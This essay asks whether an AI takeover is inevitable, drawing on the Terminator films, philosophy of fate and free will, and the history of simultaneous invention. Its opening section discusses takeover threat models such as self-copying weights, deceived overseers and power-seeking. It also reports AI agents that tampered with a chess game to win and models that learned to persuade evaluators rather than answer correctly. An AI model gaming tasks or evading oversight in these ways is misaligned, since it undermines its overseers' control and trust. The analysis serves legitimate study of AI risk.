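# Is an AI catastrophe inevitable? Determinism, contingency and foresight

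## What it means to call an AI catastrophe inevitable

To call an AI catastrophe inevitable is to claim that AI systems will one day take control from humanity and that people can no longer prevent it. Many people know the claim from the film *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), in which a machine from the future tells the hero, John Connor, that "Judgment Day is inevitable". In the films, Judgment Day is the day Skynet, a military computer network, attacks humanity by starting a nuclear war. The line raises a real question in AI safety, which is whether people could still avert an AI takeover once the conditions for it exist.

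The Terminator films give four answers to whether the catastrophe can be prevented. In *The Terminator* (1984), events form a closed loop. Skynet sends a killer machine back from 2029 to murder Sarah Connor before she can bear the son who will lead the human resistance, the resistance sends a soldier to protect her, and the soldier fathers the son. The pop-culture site Overthinking It (2009) points out that the script still includes the line "the future is not set", which fits poorly with the plot. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the future can be changed. Sarah carves "NO FATE" into a picnic table, the heroes destroy the research from which Skynet would have grown, and they seem to have prevented the war. In *Terminator 3*, the war has only been delayed. Nobody can stop it, because Skynet has become software on computers all over the world, with no core to destroy. *Terminator: Dark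 Fate* (2019) discards the third film's events. Sarah did prevent Skynet, but a different AI, Legion, starts much the same war.

Chattaway (2009), in an essay for *Christianity Today*, links these swings to their times, with fear of nuclear war behind the 1984 film, relief after the Cold War behind the 1991 film, and the terrorist attacks of 2001 behind the gloom of the 2003 film. A SlashFilm essay on the ending of *Terminator 2* adds a commercial reason, that a *Terminator* sequel needs a machine war. Neither explanation is evidence about real AI. But the last two plots match claims that people make seriously. One is that effort can only delay the catastrophe. The other is that if one group holds back, another will build the same thing.

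### Takeover and its preconditions

An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales describes the core of the idea as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. He distinguishes three forms of disempowerment, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises. AI systems might dominate people by actively exercising power over them, most crudely through a war like Skynet's. They might incapacitate people by undermining their power to get what they want. Or they might disenfranchise people by playing the key role in determining humanity's future, which could happen while everyone stays alive and well fed.

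The word "lasting" separates takeover from the broader term "loss of control", which researchers have not agreed how to define. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares existing definitions and finds no common one. Some require that there be no clear path to regaining control, while others allow for recovery. Some require AI that surpasses human intelligence, while Stuart Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Takeover is at the severe end of all these definitions. If a system escapes oversight for a weekend and engineers then shut it down, they have lost control of it temporarily, but it has not taken over.

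An AI takeover, as defined here, can be fast or slow. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow route, which it contrasts with abrupt takeover. As AI replaces human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and government, people could lose the influence they have through voting and consumer choice, without any machine attacking them. Tim Miller, who directed *Dark Fate*, told The Georgia Straight before its release that he too expected a "soft apocalypse", in which people let AI decide more and more until they stop trying to decide for themselves. The slow route does not clearly fit the part of the definition that says "against human wishes", because people may welcome every step. The result can still reasonably be called a takeover if AI systems end up in control and people would take that control back if they could. Chin and colleagues point to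 another kind of catastrophe that falls outside the definition, in which AI could disrupt society so badly that humans lose control of it and nothing else gains control.

Four preconditions make a takeover possible: systems that can carry out long plans, aims that differ from their developers', access to real resources, and oversight that can fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, covers these preconditions under three headings: what a system can do, whether it tends to use those abilities against human intentions, and where people deploy it.

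*SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in current AI models, lists relevant abilities beyond planning: agency, deception, situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it), the ability to copy itself and adapt without help, and the ability to do AI research. The World Economic Forum's *Return of the killer robots* quotes Edward Grefenstette of Facebook AI Research, who in 2019 called the imminent danger of human-level AI "an unrealistic prospect" because progress still came in very specific skills within controlled domains. That reason no longer holds now that general-purpose systems exist, though his conclusion may still be right.

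An AI system's aims can differ from its developers' in at least two ways, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment illustrating each. First, developers may reward an imperfect proxy for what they want. In one study, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but not better at answering correctly. Second, a system may learn the wrong goal from sound training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A person could also deliberately direct a system to undermine human control, either out of malice or because they believe AI should be free of such control.

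Access determines how much an ability or a bad aim matters. An AI agent with access to cloud computing could create new computing resources for itself or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) elsewhere, but a customer-service chatbot doesn't have that access. Oversight includes everything people use to notice and correct what a system does, up to switching it off. It can fail because a system deceives its overseers or because a company under competitive pressure spends less on safeguards.

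All four conditions come in degrees and develop gradually, so "once the preconditions exist" does not refer to a precise moment.

### Inevitable for whom, and from when

The slogan "no fate but what we make" doesn't specify who "we" are. Overthinking It's *No Fate But What We Make* gives the example of *The Sarah Connor Chronicles*, a television series whose fans campaigned for its network, Fox, to keep it on the air when its ratings fell. They failed because the decision depended on how many households watched and on advertising revenue. Nothing the fans could have done would have saved the series, although Fox could have saved it at a cost.

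An outcome is inevitable for an actor from a given time if it occurs on every course still open to that actor from then on. It is avoidable if there is at least one such course on which it does not occur. Chin and colleagues also treat control as relative to the actor, so that one group may be in control of a situation in which another has lost it.

Suppose that five companies could each build an AI system that would take over, and that whenever one company considers stopping, the other four go ahead regardless. The takeover is then inevitable for any one company, because it happens whether that company builds or stops. The five together could still prevent it. Of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations of building and stopping, 31 lead to a takeover, and the exception is the one in which all five stop. A chief executive who says "we cannot prevent this" and a regulator who tells the five companies "you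 can" may therefore both be right.

The example assumes that one company's decision to stop would not persuade the others. If it would, the takeover was never inevitable for that company, which could have avoided it by stopping. A takeover can also become inevitable over time. If one company finishes its system and publishes it for anyone to copy, the thirty-second combination is no longer possible, and the five cannot avoid in June a takeover they could have avoided in January. Courses that close in this way do not reopen, because any route that will be available later, including one through an invention nobody has made yet, already counts among the courses open now.

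Inevitability is easily confused with several older ideas. Causal determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix one future. That future might be one in which people prevent a takeover, though whether a fixed future leaves anyone more than one option is a philosophical question. Fatalism is the thesis that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does. (Usage varies, and lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame use the word only for the view that fate rules out free will.) Technological determinism is the thesis that human choice barely alters the path of technology, and that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Historical contingency, by contrast, means that an outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. Of these ideas, only fatalism about an outcome makes it inevitable for everyone by definition.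 A technological determinist might believe that someone was always going to invent the aeroplane and still think that air safety depended on human choices.

### Three links

The claim that an AI takeover is inevitable breaks into three links:

1. Somebody will build systems that meet the preconditions.
2. A takeover follows from such systems if nobody stops it.
3. Nobody stops it in time.

The claim that an AI catastrophe is inevitable requires all three links: people build the systems, the systems move to take over, and nobody stops them. If nobody builds the systems, there is nothing that could take over. If the systems exist but don't try to take over, perhaps because their aims are flawed in ways that never lead them to seek power, people live with imperfect machines, as they already do. If someone confines, repairs or switches off the systems, people keep control. An intervention can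 also come early enough to prevent the systems from being built, which breaks the first link rather than the third.

The chance of a takeover is the chance of the first link, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given both. If each of these were, for illustration, 90 percent, the chance of a takeover would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, which is frighteningly high but far from certain.

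A catastrophe can be certain without being inevitable. Suppose all five companies are sure to build. The takeover is then certain to happen, but until they finish, all five could still stop and avoid it. To make the takeover inevitable for them, the third link has to be that nobody *can* stop it in time, and it is much harder to find evidence for that than evidence that nobody will.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different links. The record of invention and experiments that re-run history bear on the first, because they help to show whether a technology arrives anyway when a particular inventor drops out. Models of competition, historical cases of restraint and recent attempts to slow AI bear on the first and the third, because they concern whether rivals can stop building and whether anyone can make them stop. Near misses bear mainly on the third, since in each one a person, a safeguard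 or luck stopped the catastrophe.

The main evidence for the second link is argument. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the "Problem of Power-Seeking", an argument with several steps: AI systems might seek power in pursuit of their goals, they might obtain it, and this could lead to catastrophe. On the first step, the argument claims that dangerous power-seeking is likely under certain assumptions. To show that catastrophe is inevitable, it would have to establish more than likelihood at this step and every later one. Tests of existing systems help check the assumptions, and incidents also show what oversight caught and what it missed, which is relevant to the third link. A forecast of takeover gives a single probability for all three links together. Unlike the other evidence, a sound philosophical argument about fate would settle the question without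 any examination of AI systems.

### Where AI stands in October 2026

As of October 2026, two of the four preconditions, access to real resources and oversight that can fail, are plainly present, at least in part. Companies let AI agents run code and use the internet, and in the summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security evaluations. The other two preconditions, which concern aims and long plans, are in dispute. Nobody doubts that models sometimes do things their developers did not intend. In a 2025 experiment recounted in *SysAdmin*, Bondarenko and colleagues told AI agents to beat a chess engine, and some that were losing tampered with the game. But *SysAdmin* also distinguishes single unsanctioned acts in controlled settings from loss of control, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February,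 says the evidence cannot yet show whether today's tendencies would grow into the dangerous kind. The report also found that a loss of control would require a system to combine several abilities over extended periods in the real world. It judged this "beyond current systems", which did not "pose immediate loss of control risks". Chin and colleagues, writing in July, hold that the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time, though their definition includes far milder losses than a takeover. The February judgement is more relevant to takeover, but it predates the summer's break-ins, and the companies have since released more capable models than those it assessed.

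## Philosophical arguments: whether a determined future is an unavoidable one

Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether a fixed future makes effort pointless. Applied to AI, the reasoning is that a takeover is either coming or it isn't, so effort is wasted either way, however capable today's systems are and however well people oversee them. Some versions of the argument start from the laws of nature, and others start only from the idea that statements about the future are already true or false. Philosophers now agree that most versions rest on mistakes. One version, the consequence argument, is still in serious dispute, but even if it is sound, it gives little support to the claim that an AI catastrophe is inevitable.

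### Causal determinism

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave determinism its classic form in 1814. He imagined an intelligence, now known as Laplace's demon, that knew the position and velocity of every particle at one moment and all the forces acting on them. It could calculate the entire past and future.

Modern definitions of determinism don't mention the demon. *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard definition, which is that a complete description of the world at any time, together with a complete statement of the laws of nature, logically entails a complete description of the world at any other time. The American philosopher David Lewis preferred a slightly stronger version, in which any two possible worlds that share our laws and match exactly at one time also match at every other time.

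Neither definition involves prediction. A world could be deterministic even if nobody in it could ever measure or calculate enough to foresee what happens next. The worry that determinism turns people into marionettes doesn't depend on prediction either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains, people are alarmed that the distant past controls everything they do now. Some people think quantum physics has refuted determinism, but that is controversial. Because nobody knows whether our world is deterministic, the arguments take the form "if determinism is true, then ...".

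### The Idle Argument

The Idle Argument, also called the Lazy Argument, is an ancient case for doing nothing. Cicero, in *de Fato*, a dialogue of 44 BC, presents it with the example of a sick person:

1. If it is your fate to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is your fate not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is your fate.
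4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

If we replace the illness with an AI takeover and the doctor with safety research, we get an argument that safety research is pointless. Cicero adds that the argument also works without the word "fate", if we say instead that it has been either true or false from all eternity that you will recover. He thought the name "idle argument" was apt, since anyone who accepted the argument would have no reason to do anything.

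Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected the Idle Argument. He defined fate as an unalterable chain of circumstances but, according to Gellius's *Noctes Atticae*, also held that people control their own plans and decisions. He objected to the words "whether or not" in the argument, and he distinguished simple facts from complex ones. In a simple case, if Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he may die on that day whatever he does. In a complex case, Laius may be fated to have a son, Oedipus, but it doesn't follow that he will have a son whether or not he sleeps with a woman. Similarly, Milo can't be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Chrysippus thought recovery from an illness was also complex. If a patient recovers because a doctor treats him, the doctor's visit is as much fated as the recovery. In the translation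 at the Logic Museum, his word for such linked events is "condestinate".

This reply removes the support for the first two premises, which are true only if the outcome is independent of the effort. An outcome can be fated and still depend on effort. Finding out whether safety research makes a difference requires knowledge of AI, just as finding out whether a doctor makes a difference requires knowledge of medicine. Chrysippus's category of simple facts allows for outcomes that no effort can affect, but anyone who puts an AI takeover in that category has to give evidence that it belongs there.

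The Idle Argument, also called the Lazy Argument, still has sympathisers. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) argues that most of Alexander's ancient attacks on the Stoics fail, but that his version of the Lazy Argument does not. Cicero was more impressed by an objection from Carneades, a later head of Plato's Academy. Carneades argued that if earlier causes produce everything, then all events belong to one tightly woven web, necessity produces everything, and nothing is in our power. Since something plainly is in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate.

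Chrysippus argued that a decision can have causes without being necessary. Someone who pushes a cylinder starts it moving, but it rolls because of its shape. Similarly, something a person sees may prompt a decision, but the decision comes from the person's own nature. Carneades could reply that the person's nature has causes too. This objection is much better than the Idle Argument, because Carneades can accept that calling the doctor may cure the patient. He would question whether the patient ever had a choice about calling.

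### "It will happen" and "it must happen"

The version of the Idle Argument that relies on eternal truths invites a mistake in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. It is a necessary truth that if it will rain tomorrow, then it will rain tomorrow. That doesn't make rain necessary, because the sentence would be just as true before a dry day. With □ for "necessarily" and ⊃ for "if ... then", the mistaken inference is:

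□(P ⊃ Q)
P
Therefore, □Q

The necessity in the first line applies to the link between P and Q, not to P or Q separately. To derive □Q, we would need the second premise to be □P rather than P. "If there will be an AI takeover, then there will be an AI takeover" is therefore no reason to think a takeover is unavoidable, even if one will happen.

Aristotle discussed the problem in *On Interpretation*, using the example of a sea battle. Either there will be a sea battle tomorrow or there won't. If it is already true today that there will be one, the admirals seem to have no choice but to fight, and if it is already false, they seem unable to fight. Aristotle replied that it is necessary that the battle either will or won't take place, but that neither outcome is itself necessary. In symbols, where □ means "necessarily" and B stands for "there will be a sea battle tomorrow", □(B ∨ ¬B) does not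 imply □B ∨ □¬B.

On the traditional reading, Aristotle also denied that B is true or false today. Epicurus denied this too, because he feared that if a statement about the future were already true, fate would control the event. Cicero thought the fear was groundless. He argued that a statement can have been true from all eternity without any eternal causes forcing it to come true, and that people who insist a true statement about the future can't become false are only explaining what words mean. Most philosophers now agree with Cicero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they almost universally accept that there can be truths about all our future actions while we remain able to act otherwise.

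### The consequence argument

Determinism is a stronger starting point for arguing that the future is unavoidable than the truth of statements about the future, because it adds laws and a past that nobody can alter. Incompatibilists, who think that determinism would rule out free will, usually rely on the consequence argument. Peter van Inwagen gives its best-known form in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). He argues that if determinism is true, our actions are consequences of the laws of nature and of events in the remote past. We have no say over either, so we have no say over their consequences, including what we do now. Compatibilists deny that this argument succeeds.

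Van Inwagen made this precise with an operator, N. "Np" means that p is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. He proposed two rules for it:

- **Alpha:** from □p, infer Np. Nobody has a choice about what is logically necessary.
- **Beta:** from Np and N(p ⊃ q), infer Nq. If nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about p's leading to q, then nobody has a choice about q.

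Beta transfers the lack of choice from causes to consequences, and examples make it seem valid. For instance, if nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes, and nobody has a choice about whether all life on Earth ends if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether life on Earth ends.

Let H be the complete state of the world at some time before there were any people, L all the laws of nature together, and P any true statement at all. The argument then goes as follows:

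1. □((H & L) ⊃ P). This follows from determinism.
2. □(H ⊃ (L ⊃ P)). This is the first line rearranged.
3. N(H ⊃ (L ⊃ P)). This follows from line 2 by Alpha.
4. NH. This is a premise: nobody has a choice about the remote past.
5. N(L ⊃ P). This follows from lines 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL. This is another premise: nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. NP. This follows from lines 5 and 6 by Beta.

The argument doesn't repeat the mistake about rain, because one of its premises is that nobody has a choice about H and L, not just that they are true.

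Since P can be any truth, the argument applies equally to every event. If it is sound and determinism is true, nobody has a choice about what happens, whether that is AI systems taking over in 2050 or people keeping control of AI for good. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a takeover rather than a safe outcome. Someone who wants to use it to show that catastrophe is inevitable must first establish in some other way that the catastrophe will happen.

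Incompatibilists and compatibilists widely agree that determinism would not make choices ineffective, so neither position supports the Idle Argument. If a company shuts down a dangerous system because its engineers chose to, their choice made the difference, even if it had earlier causes.

### Objections to the consequence argument

Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a flaw in rule Beta in 1996. Together with Alpha, Beta implies that if nobody has a choice about p (Np) and nobody has a choice about q (Nq), then nobody has a choice about "p and q". It is logically necessary that p ⊃ (q ⊃ (p & q)), so by Alpha nobody has a choice about that. From this and Np, Beta yields N(q ⊃ (p & q)), and from that and Nq, it yields N(p & q).

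But this result is false. Imagine a fair coin that nobody tosses, although someone could have. Let p be "the coin does not land heads" and q "the coin does not land tails". Both are true. Nobody could have made sure that the coin landed heads, so nobody had a choice about p, and the same goes for tails and q. Yet someone did have a choice about "p and q", because tossing the coin would have made it false.

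Van Inwagen conceded that Beta is invalid and replaced N with a stricter operator, which applies to p only if nobody could ever have done anything such that p *might* then have been false. The coin is no longer a counterexample, since tossing it might have produced heads. Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield instead suggested combining the past and the laws into one proposition, H & L, about which nobody has a choice, and extending this lack of choice only to what H & L logically entails. That is enough to derive NP. McKay and Johnson therefore refuted the argument's original rule but not its underlying idea.

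David Lewis's reply, from 1981, goes deeper because it challenges the premises about the past and the laws. Suppose that determinism is true and that Lewis kept his hand down during a vote, though he was able to raise it. Had he raised it, either the past or the laws would have had to be different. The consequence argument treats this as absurd, since nobody can change the past or break a law of nature. Lewis answered that the argument confuses two claims:

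- I was able to do something such that, if I had done it, the past or the laws would have been different.
- I was able to do something that would have *caused* the past or the laws to be different.

A compatibilist needs only the first ability, and only the second would be incredible. On Lewis's theory of counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened if things had been different), if he had raised his hand, the past would have been the same until shortly before his decision, and the laws would have been very slightly different to allow the change. Raising his hand would not have caused that difference in the laws. Other philosophers keep the laws fixed, so the past would have been at least somewhat different all the way back to the Big Bang.

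Lewis's distinction is also a problem for van Inwagen's repaired operator. The new premise about the laws is that nobody could do anything such that the laws might then have been different, but Lewis was prepared to grant that ability. Incompatibilists can fairly respond that even this ability is hard to believe in. It is natural to think that we can do only what fits the actual past and laws. If so, in a deterministic world we can never do anything except what we do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Lewis's reply defeats the argument as a proof that compatibilism is absurd, but does not settle this underlying disagreement. It also finds a growing consensus for incompatibilism among people who write about the traditional problem.

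### Avoiding things in a deterministic world

In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, argues that determinism doesn't imply that harms are inevitable. "Inevitable" means "unavoidable", and he holds that avoiding is something agents do and can do in a deterministic world. One of his illustrations is the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a simple rule determines each state from the one before. Nothing in the grid happens by chance, yet someone could in principle build a pattern that detects another pattern on a collision course and moves out of the way. On Dennett's account, evolution has done something similar in our world by producing creatures that are better and better at anticipating and avoiding harm.

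An incompatibilist will answer that people want a different kind of avoidability, the ability to act in more than one way with the past and the laws exactly as they are. On this view, nobody in a deterministic world has that ability. When someone ducks under a thrown brick, the past and the laws had already settled that she would duck, so the brick was never going to hit her. More than one future seems possible only because people can't see far ahead.

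Dennett and the incompatibilist each describe a real kind of avoidability. Dennett's is the kind that matters to someone deciding whether to work on AI safety, because it concerns whether the outcome depends on the work. The incompatibilist's matters more to regret and blame, where we ask whether people who acted badly could have acted well in exactly the same circumstances. But if determinism leaves only one course open to anyone, then everything that happens is inevitable in the incompatibilist's sense, including every successful rescue. The word would no longer distinguish a takeover that engineers could stop by pulling a plug from one that nobody could stop by any means.

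### Why chance would not give control

An undetermined event is not automatically under anyone's control, so people who hope quantum physics will rescue free will need more than evidence that the future isn't fixed. If a decision had no sufficient cause, it might be no more up to the person than the spin of a roulette wheel in her brain. Philosophers call this kind of argument the "Mind argument". Speaks (2009), in *van Inwagen's criticism of agent-causal theories*, explains it as an attempt to show that indeterminism at key points makes an action seem random and so undermines freedom.

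Van Inwagen takes this problem seriously, even though he is an incompatibilist. In a thought experiment quoted in Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012), God returns the universe to exactly the same state a thousand times and lets it run. Suppose a woman deciding whether to lie does so in about half of the replays and tells the truth in the rest. Nothing about her explains the difference, so it looks like luck. Peped objects that van Inwagen wrongly turns possibilities into probabilities. In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo makes the related argument that libertarians, the incompatibilists who believe we have free will, can't plausibly separate undetermined choices from openly randomised outcomes. This argument doesn't rely solely on the step Peped criticises.

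Libertarians have two main replies. Robert Kane argues that a person's reasons can cause a choice without guaranteeing it, so the choice is undetermined but still hers. Roderick Chisholm and others hold that the person herself causes the choice and that nothing causes her to do so. Many philosophers find Chisholm's idea incoherent, and on Kane's view the person's reasons still have causes outside her control.

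Whatever the right account of free choice, determinism is neither necessary nor sufficient for inevitability. Suppose a sealed bomb will go off if a certain atom decays within the hour. If the decay is pure chance, the explosion isn't determined, but nobody without access to the bomb can prevent it. An ordinary kitchen fire, on the other hand, may have been determined since the Big Bang and still be easy to put out.

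### What a visitor from the future could do

If a time traveller has already seen the catastrophe, like the machine in *Terminator 3*, that seems to be stronger evidence for fate than any argument about laws. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, Lewis (1976) used the story of Tim, who hates his grandfather, to argue that time travel is consistent. Grandfather died in bed in 1957. Tim travels back to 1920, buys a rifle and practises. In 1921 he waits twenty yards from Grandfather, ready to shoot him.

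Tim can kill Grandfather, since he has the weapon, the skill and a clear shot. He also can't, since Grandfather lived until 1957, and no one can both die and not die in 1921. Lewis argued that these claims don't contradict each other, because "can" means something different in each. Saying that someone can do something means that doing it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which facts. Lewis could speak Finnish in the sense that he, unlike an ape, had the right larynx and brain, but not in the sense that he had learned it. Tim's killing Grandfather is compatible with all the facts we normally consider when we ask what someone is able to do, but not with the further fact that Grandfather survived.

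So Tim will fail for some ordinary reason, perhaps because a noise distracts him, he misses, or he loses his nerve. No mysterious force has to protect the past. Lewis adds that nobody can change the future either, if that means turning what will happen into something else. People can still make the future different from how it would have been without them, and a time traveller can do the same to the past.

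Suppose there is only one timeline, and a visitor arrives today from 2060, having lived through an AI takeover in 2050. The visitor can't prevent the takeover, but can still warn people, delay a laboratory for a month or save someone's life, provided these acts were always part of the visitor's own history. The visitor might even help cause the takeover. Lewis allowed for causal loops, as when a man learns how to build a time machine from his older self, who knows only because he was once told. Each step has an explanation, but nothing explains where the information came from.

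The visitor's testimony would be excellent evidence that the takeover *will* happen, but it would not show that people in the present are unable to prevent it. Lewis considered the objection that Tim knows he will fail, and that what is known can't be false. He replied that Tim's knowledge has two parts, a belief he holds in 1921 and the fact that the belief is correct. The belief doesn't stop him from shooting. Its correctness is partly a fact about later years, which is the kind of fact we leave out when we ask what someone can do. Lewis thought fatalists in general depend on this trick of presenting a fact about the future, such as how he will vote next autumn, as a fact about the past, that it was already true in 1548 that he would vote that way.

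We must also choose which facts to hold fixed when we ask whether AI companies can stop a takeover. We should hold fixed their staff, their money, the laws they operate under and how their rivals would respond, but not whether they will in fact stop it, because then nobody could ever do anything they don't do. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, takes Lewis's theory to be about *logical* compatibility with the chosen facts, and raises objections to it. One difficulty is that if we choose too few facts, people will seem able to do almost anything, so a claim that a company "can" stop a takeover is only as informative as the list of obstacles it takes into account.

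Lewis's account also doesn't resolve every paradox of time travel. *On Lewis's Way Out* (2026) includes a puzzle about a rocket that can fire a probe into the past. The rocket fires the probe unless a safety switch is on, and the switch comes on if and only if the rocket detects the probe's return. So the rocket fires the probe if and only if it doesn't. The puzzle doesn't involve anyone's abilities, so distinguishing two senses of "can" doesn't help. The only solution is to say that no rocket could work as described.

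A visitor can prevent the catastrophe only in stories with branching time. Lewis thought such stories were consistent, but the traveller in them doesn't change anything that happened, since his grandfather dies in one branch and still lives in the other. By the same reasoning, a visitor who prevented the takeover in our branch would not help the people in the original branch.

The 2009 collection *Terminator and Philosophy* includes a chapter by Kristie Miller on fate and changing the future, and one by Jason Blahuta on Hegel and the futility of trying to change history. Hegel, the nineteenth-century German philosopher, held that history has a rational direction, which individuals serve whether they mean to or not. A view like this suggests that stopping one inventor would achieve little, because someone else would take their place. This is a claim that many different courses of action lead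 to the same result, which doesn't follow from determinism or from truths about the future. It could be true of some inventions and not others.

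## The record of invention: whether technology follows a fixed path

On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the US patent office for nearly the same telephone. The world would probably have had telephones without either man. If AI is like the telephone, no single company or researcher can stop others from building systems that meet the preconditions for a takeover. Some writers go further and hold that technology's path barely depends on human choice.

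### The case that the future of AI is already written

The boldest recent case for a fixed path is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. It argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose now. It compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, which reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

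The essay starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. The essay argues that people discover this "tech tree" of dependencies rather than design it. Part of its evidence is that inventors who have never heard of each other often arrive at the same thing almost at once. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and running a current through it. The essay also points to similarities between societies that have had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation and his had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, a concept of zero, currency, tax officials and professional armies.

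The essay acknowledges that people have restrained some technologies, but argues that a society can easily give one up when a substitute does the job nearly as well, as coal and gas do for nuclear power. It says the real test is a technology that brings a large, quick advantage and has no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built anyway. Barnett and colleagues put AI in this group because a machine could in principle do any task, and a country that refused AI would soon fall far behind. They also argue that autonomous agents will outcompete tools that merely assist workers, since a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there, while a vacuum cleaner needs someone in the room to use it.

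They forecast the full automation of work, not an AI takeover, and they welcome it. They expect great wealth and longer lives, and the essay ends with an invitation to software engineers to apply for jobs. Anyone using the argument to show that a takeover is inevitable would also need a reason to think the automated systems would seize control.

### What dependence on earlier inventions shows

The safest part of the argument is the claim that inventions depend on earlier ones. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a "historical tech tree" that links more than 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, through over 1,700 connections. The tree's compiler worked mostly from Wikipedia and recorded each case where one invention improved on, applied or grew out of another. Some links are surprising. Revolving pistols inspired an astronomer's camera, which inspired a "photographic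 gun", which probably inspired Edison's film camera.

But a dependency sets only the earliest date an invention can appear. Glass-blowing is about 2,000 years old and water clocks are older still, so someone could have made an hourglass in Roman times. The earliest evidence of one is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after Europeans built the first fully mechanical clocks. The compiler also warns that nobody can predict the next big technology by extrapolating from the tree.

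Delays as long as the hourglass's seem unusual. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports on a study in which Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, used the AI model Claude to assess whether a wide range of inventions could have come earlier. The study found that most could not have. The aeroplane, for instance, was not possible until engines were powerful enough for their weight.

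Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* points out, however, that an invention needs a market as well as technical feasibility, and a market depends partly on what people want and what their laws allow. Demand also matters in the AI example from Barnett and colleagues, who estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022. They infer the 2020 date from the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia, which reflects how much customers had decided to spend on chips, so human decisions helped to put this prerequisite in place.

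### Counting simultaneous inventions

The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to Kelly's *Convergence* (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. One passage, quoted in The Technium, names four men in four countries who each discovered sunspots in 1611. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that inventions don't depend on any single inventor and are inevitable once their preconditions are in place, but that nobody can know in advance what will be invented.

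Robert Merton, the American sociologist, had collected 261 examples by 1961, and he drew a stronger conclusion. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", so the discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. He had good reason to think the lists were too short, because researchers often drop a project when they hear that someone else has finished it. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard, whom Kelly quotes, described doing this himself. But if every discovery made once counts as a multiple that somebody else abandoned, hardly any evidence could count against the hypothesis.

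Merton (1963) also put this more carefully in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, writing that discoveries seem to become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated *and* a good number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. Funders, governments and researchers can direct that attention elsewhere.

A list of independent discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the ideas that only one person had. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to measure the rate. In 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics, and 63 percent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once. But only 1.2 percent said it had already happened to their current project. If researchers were on average halfway through their projects, the risk for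 a whole project was about 2.5 percent.

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein got a similar figure from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers in this field deposit their finished models in a shared database before they publish, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had worked on the same protein without knowing it. They found this for 2.9 percent of proteins. The figure for patents is far lower. Until 2013, the US patent office held a proceeding to decide who had been first when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 such cases between 1998 and 2014, roughly 0.02 percent of the approximately 6.3 million successful applications.

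The patent figure probably undercounts simultaneous inventions by a lot. INSEAD Knowledge explains that several teams can share the credit for a scientific discovery, but the rules don't allow this for inventions, which makes "twins" harder to find in technology. A competitor who sees that a rival holds the patent may never file.

Clancy uses the figures for science to estimate what would happen if a researcher abandoned an idea. If there is a constant chance *p* each year that someone else publishes it, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This is 67 percent if *p* is 2 percent and 54 percent if *p* is 3 percent, so a typical idea would more likely than not stay unpublished for two decades. If *p* is 10 percent, which might be more realistic for an important idea, the chance is 12 percent.

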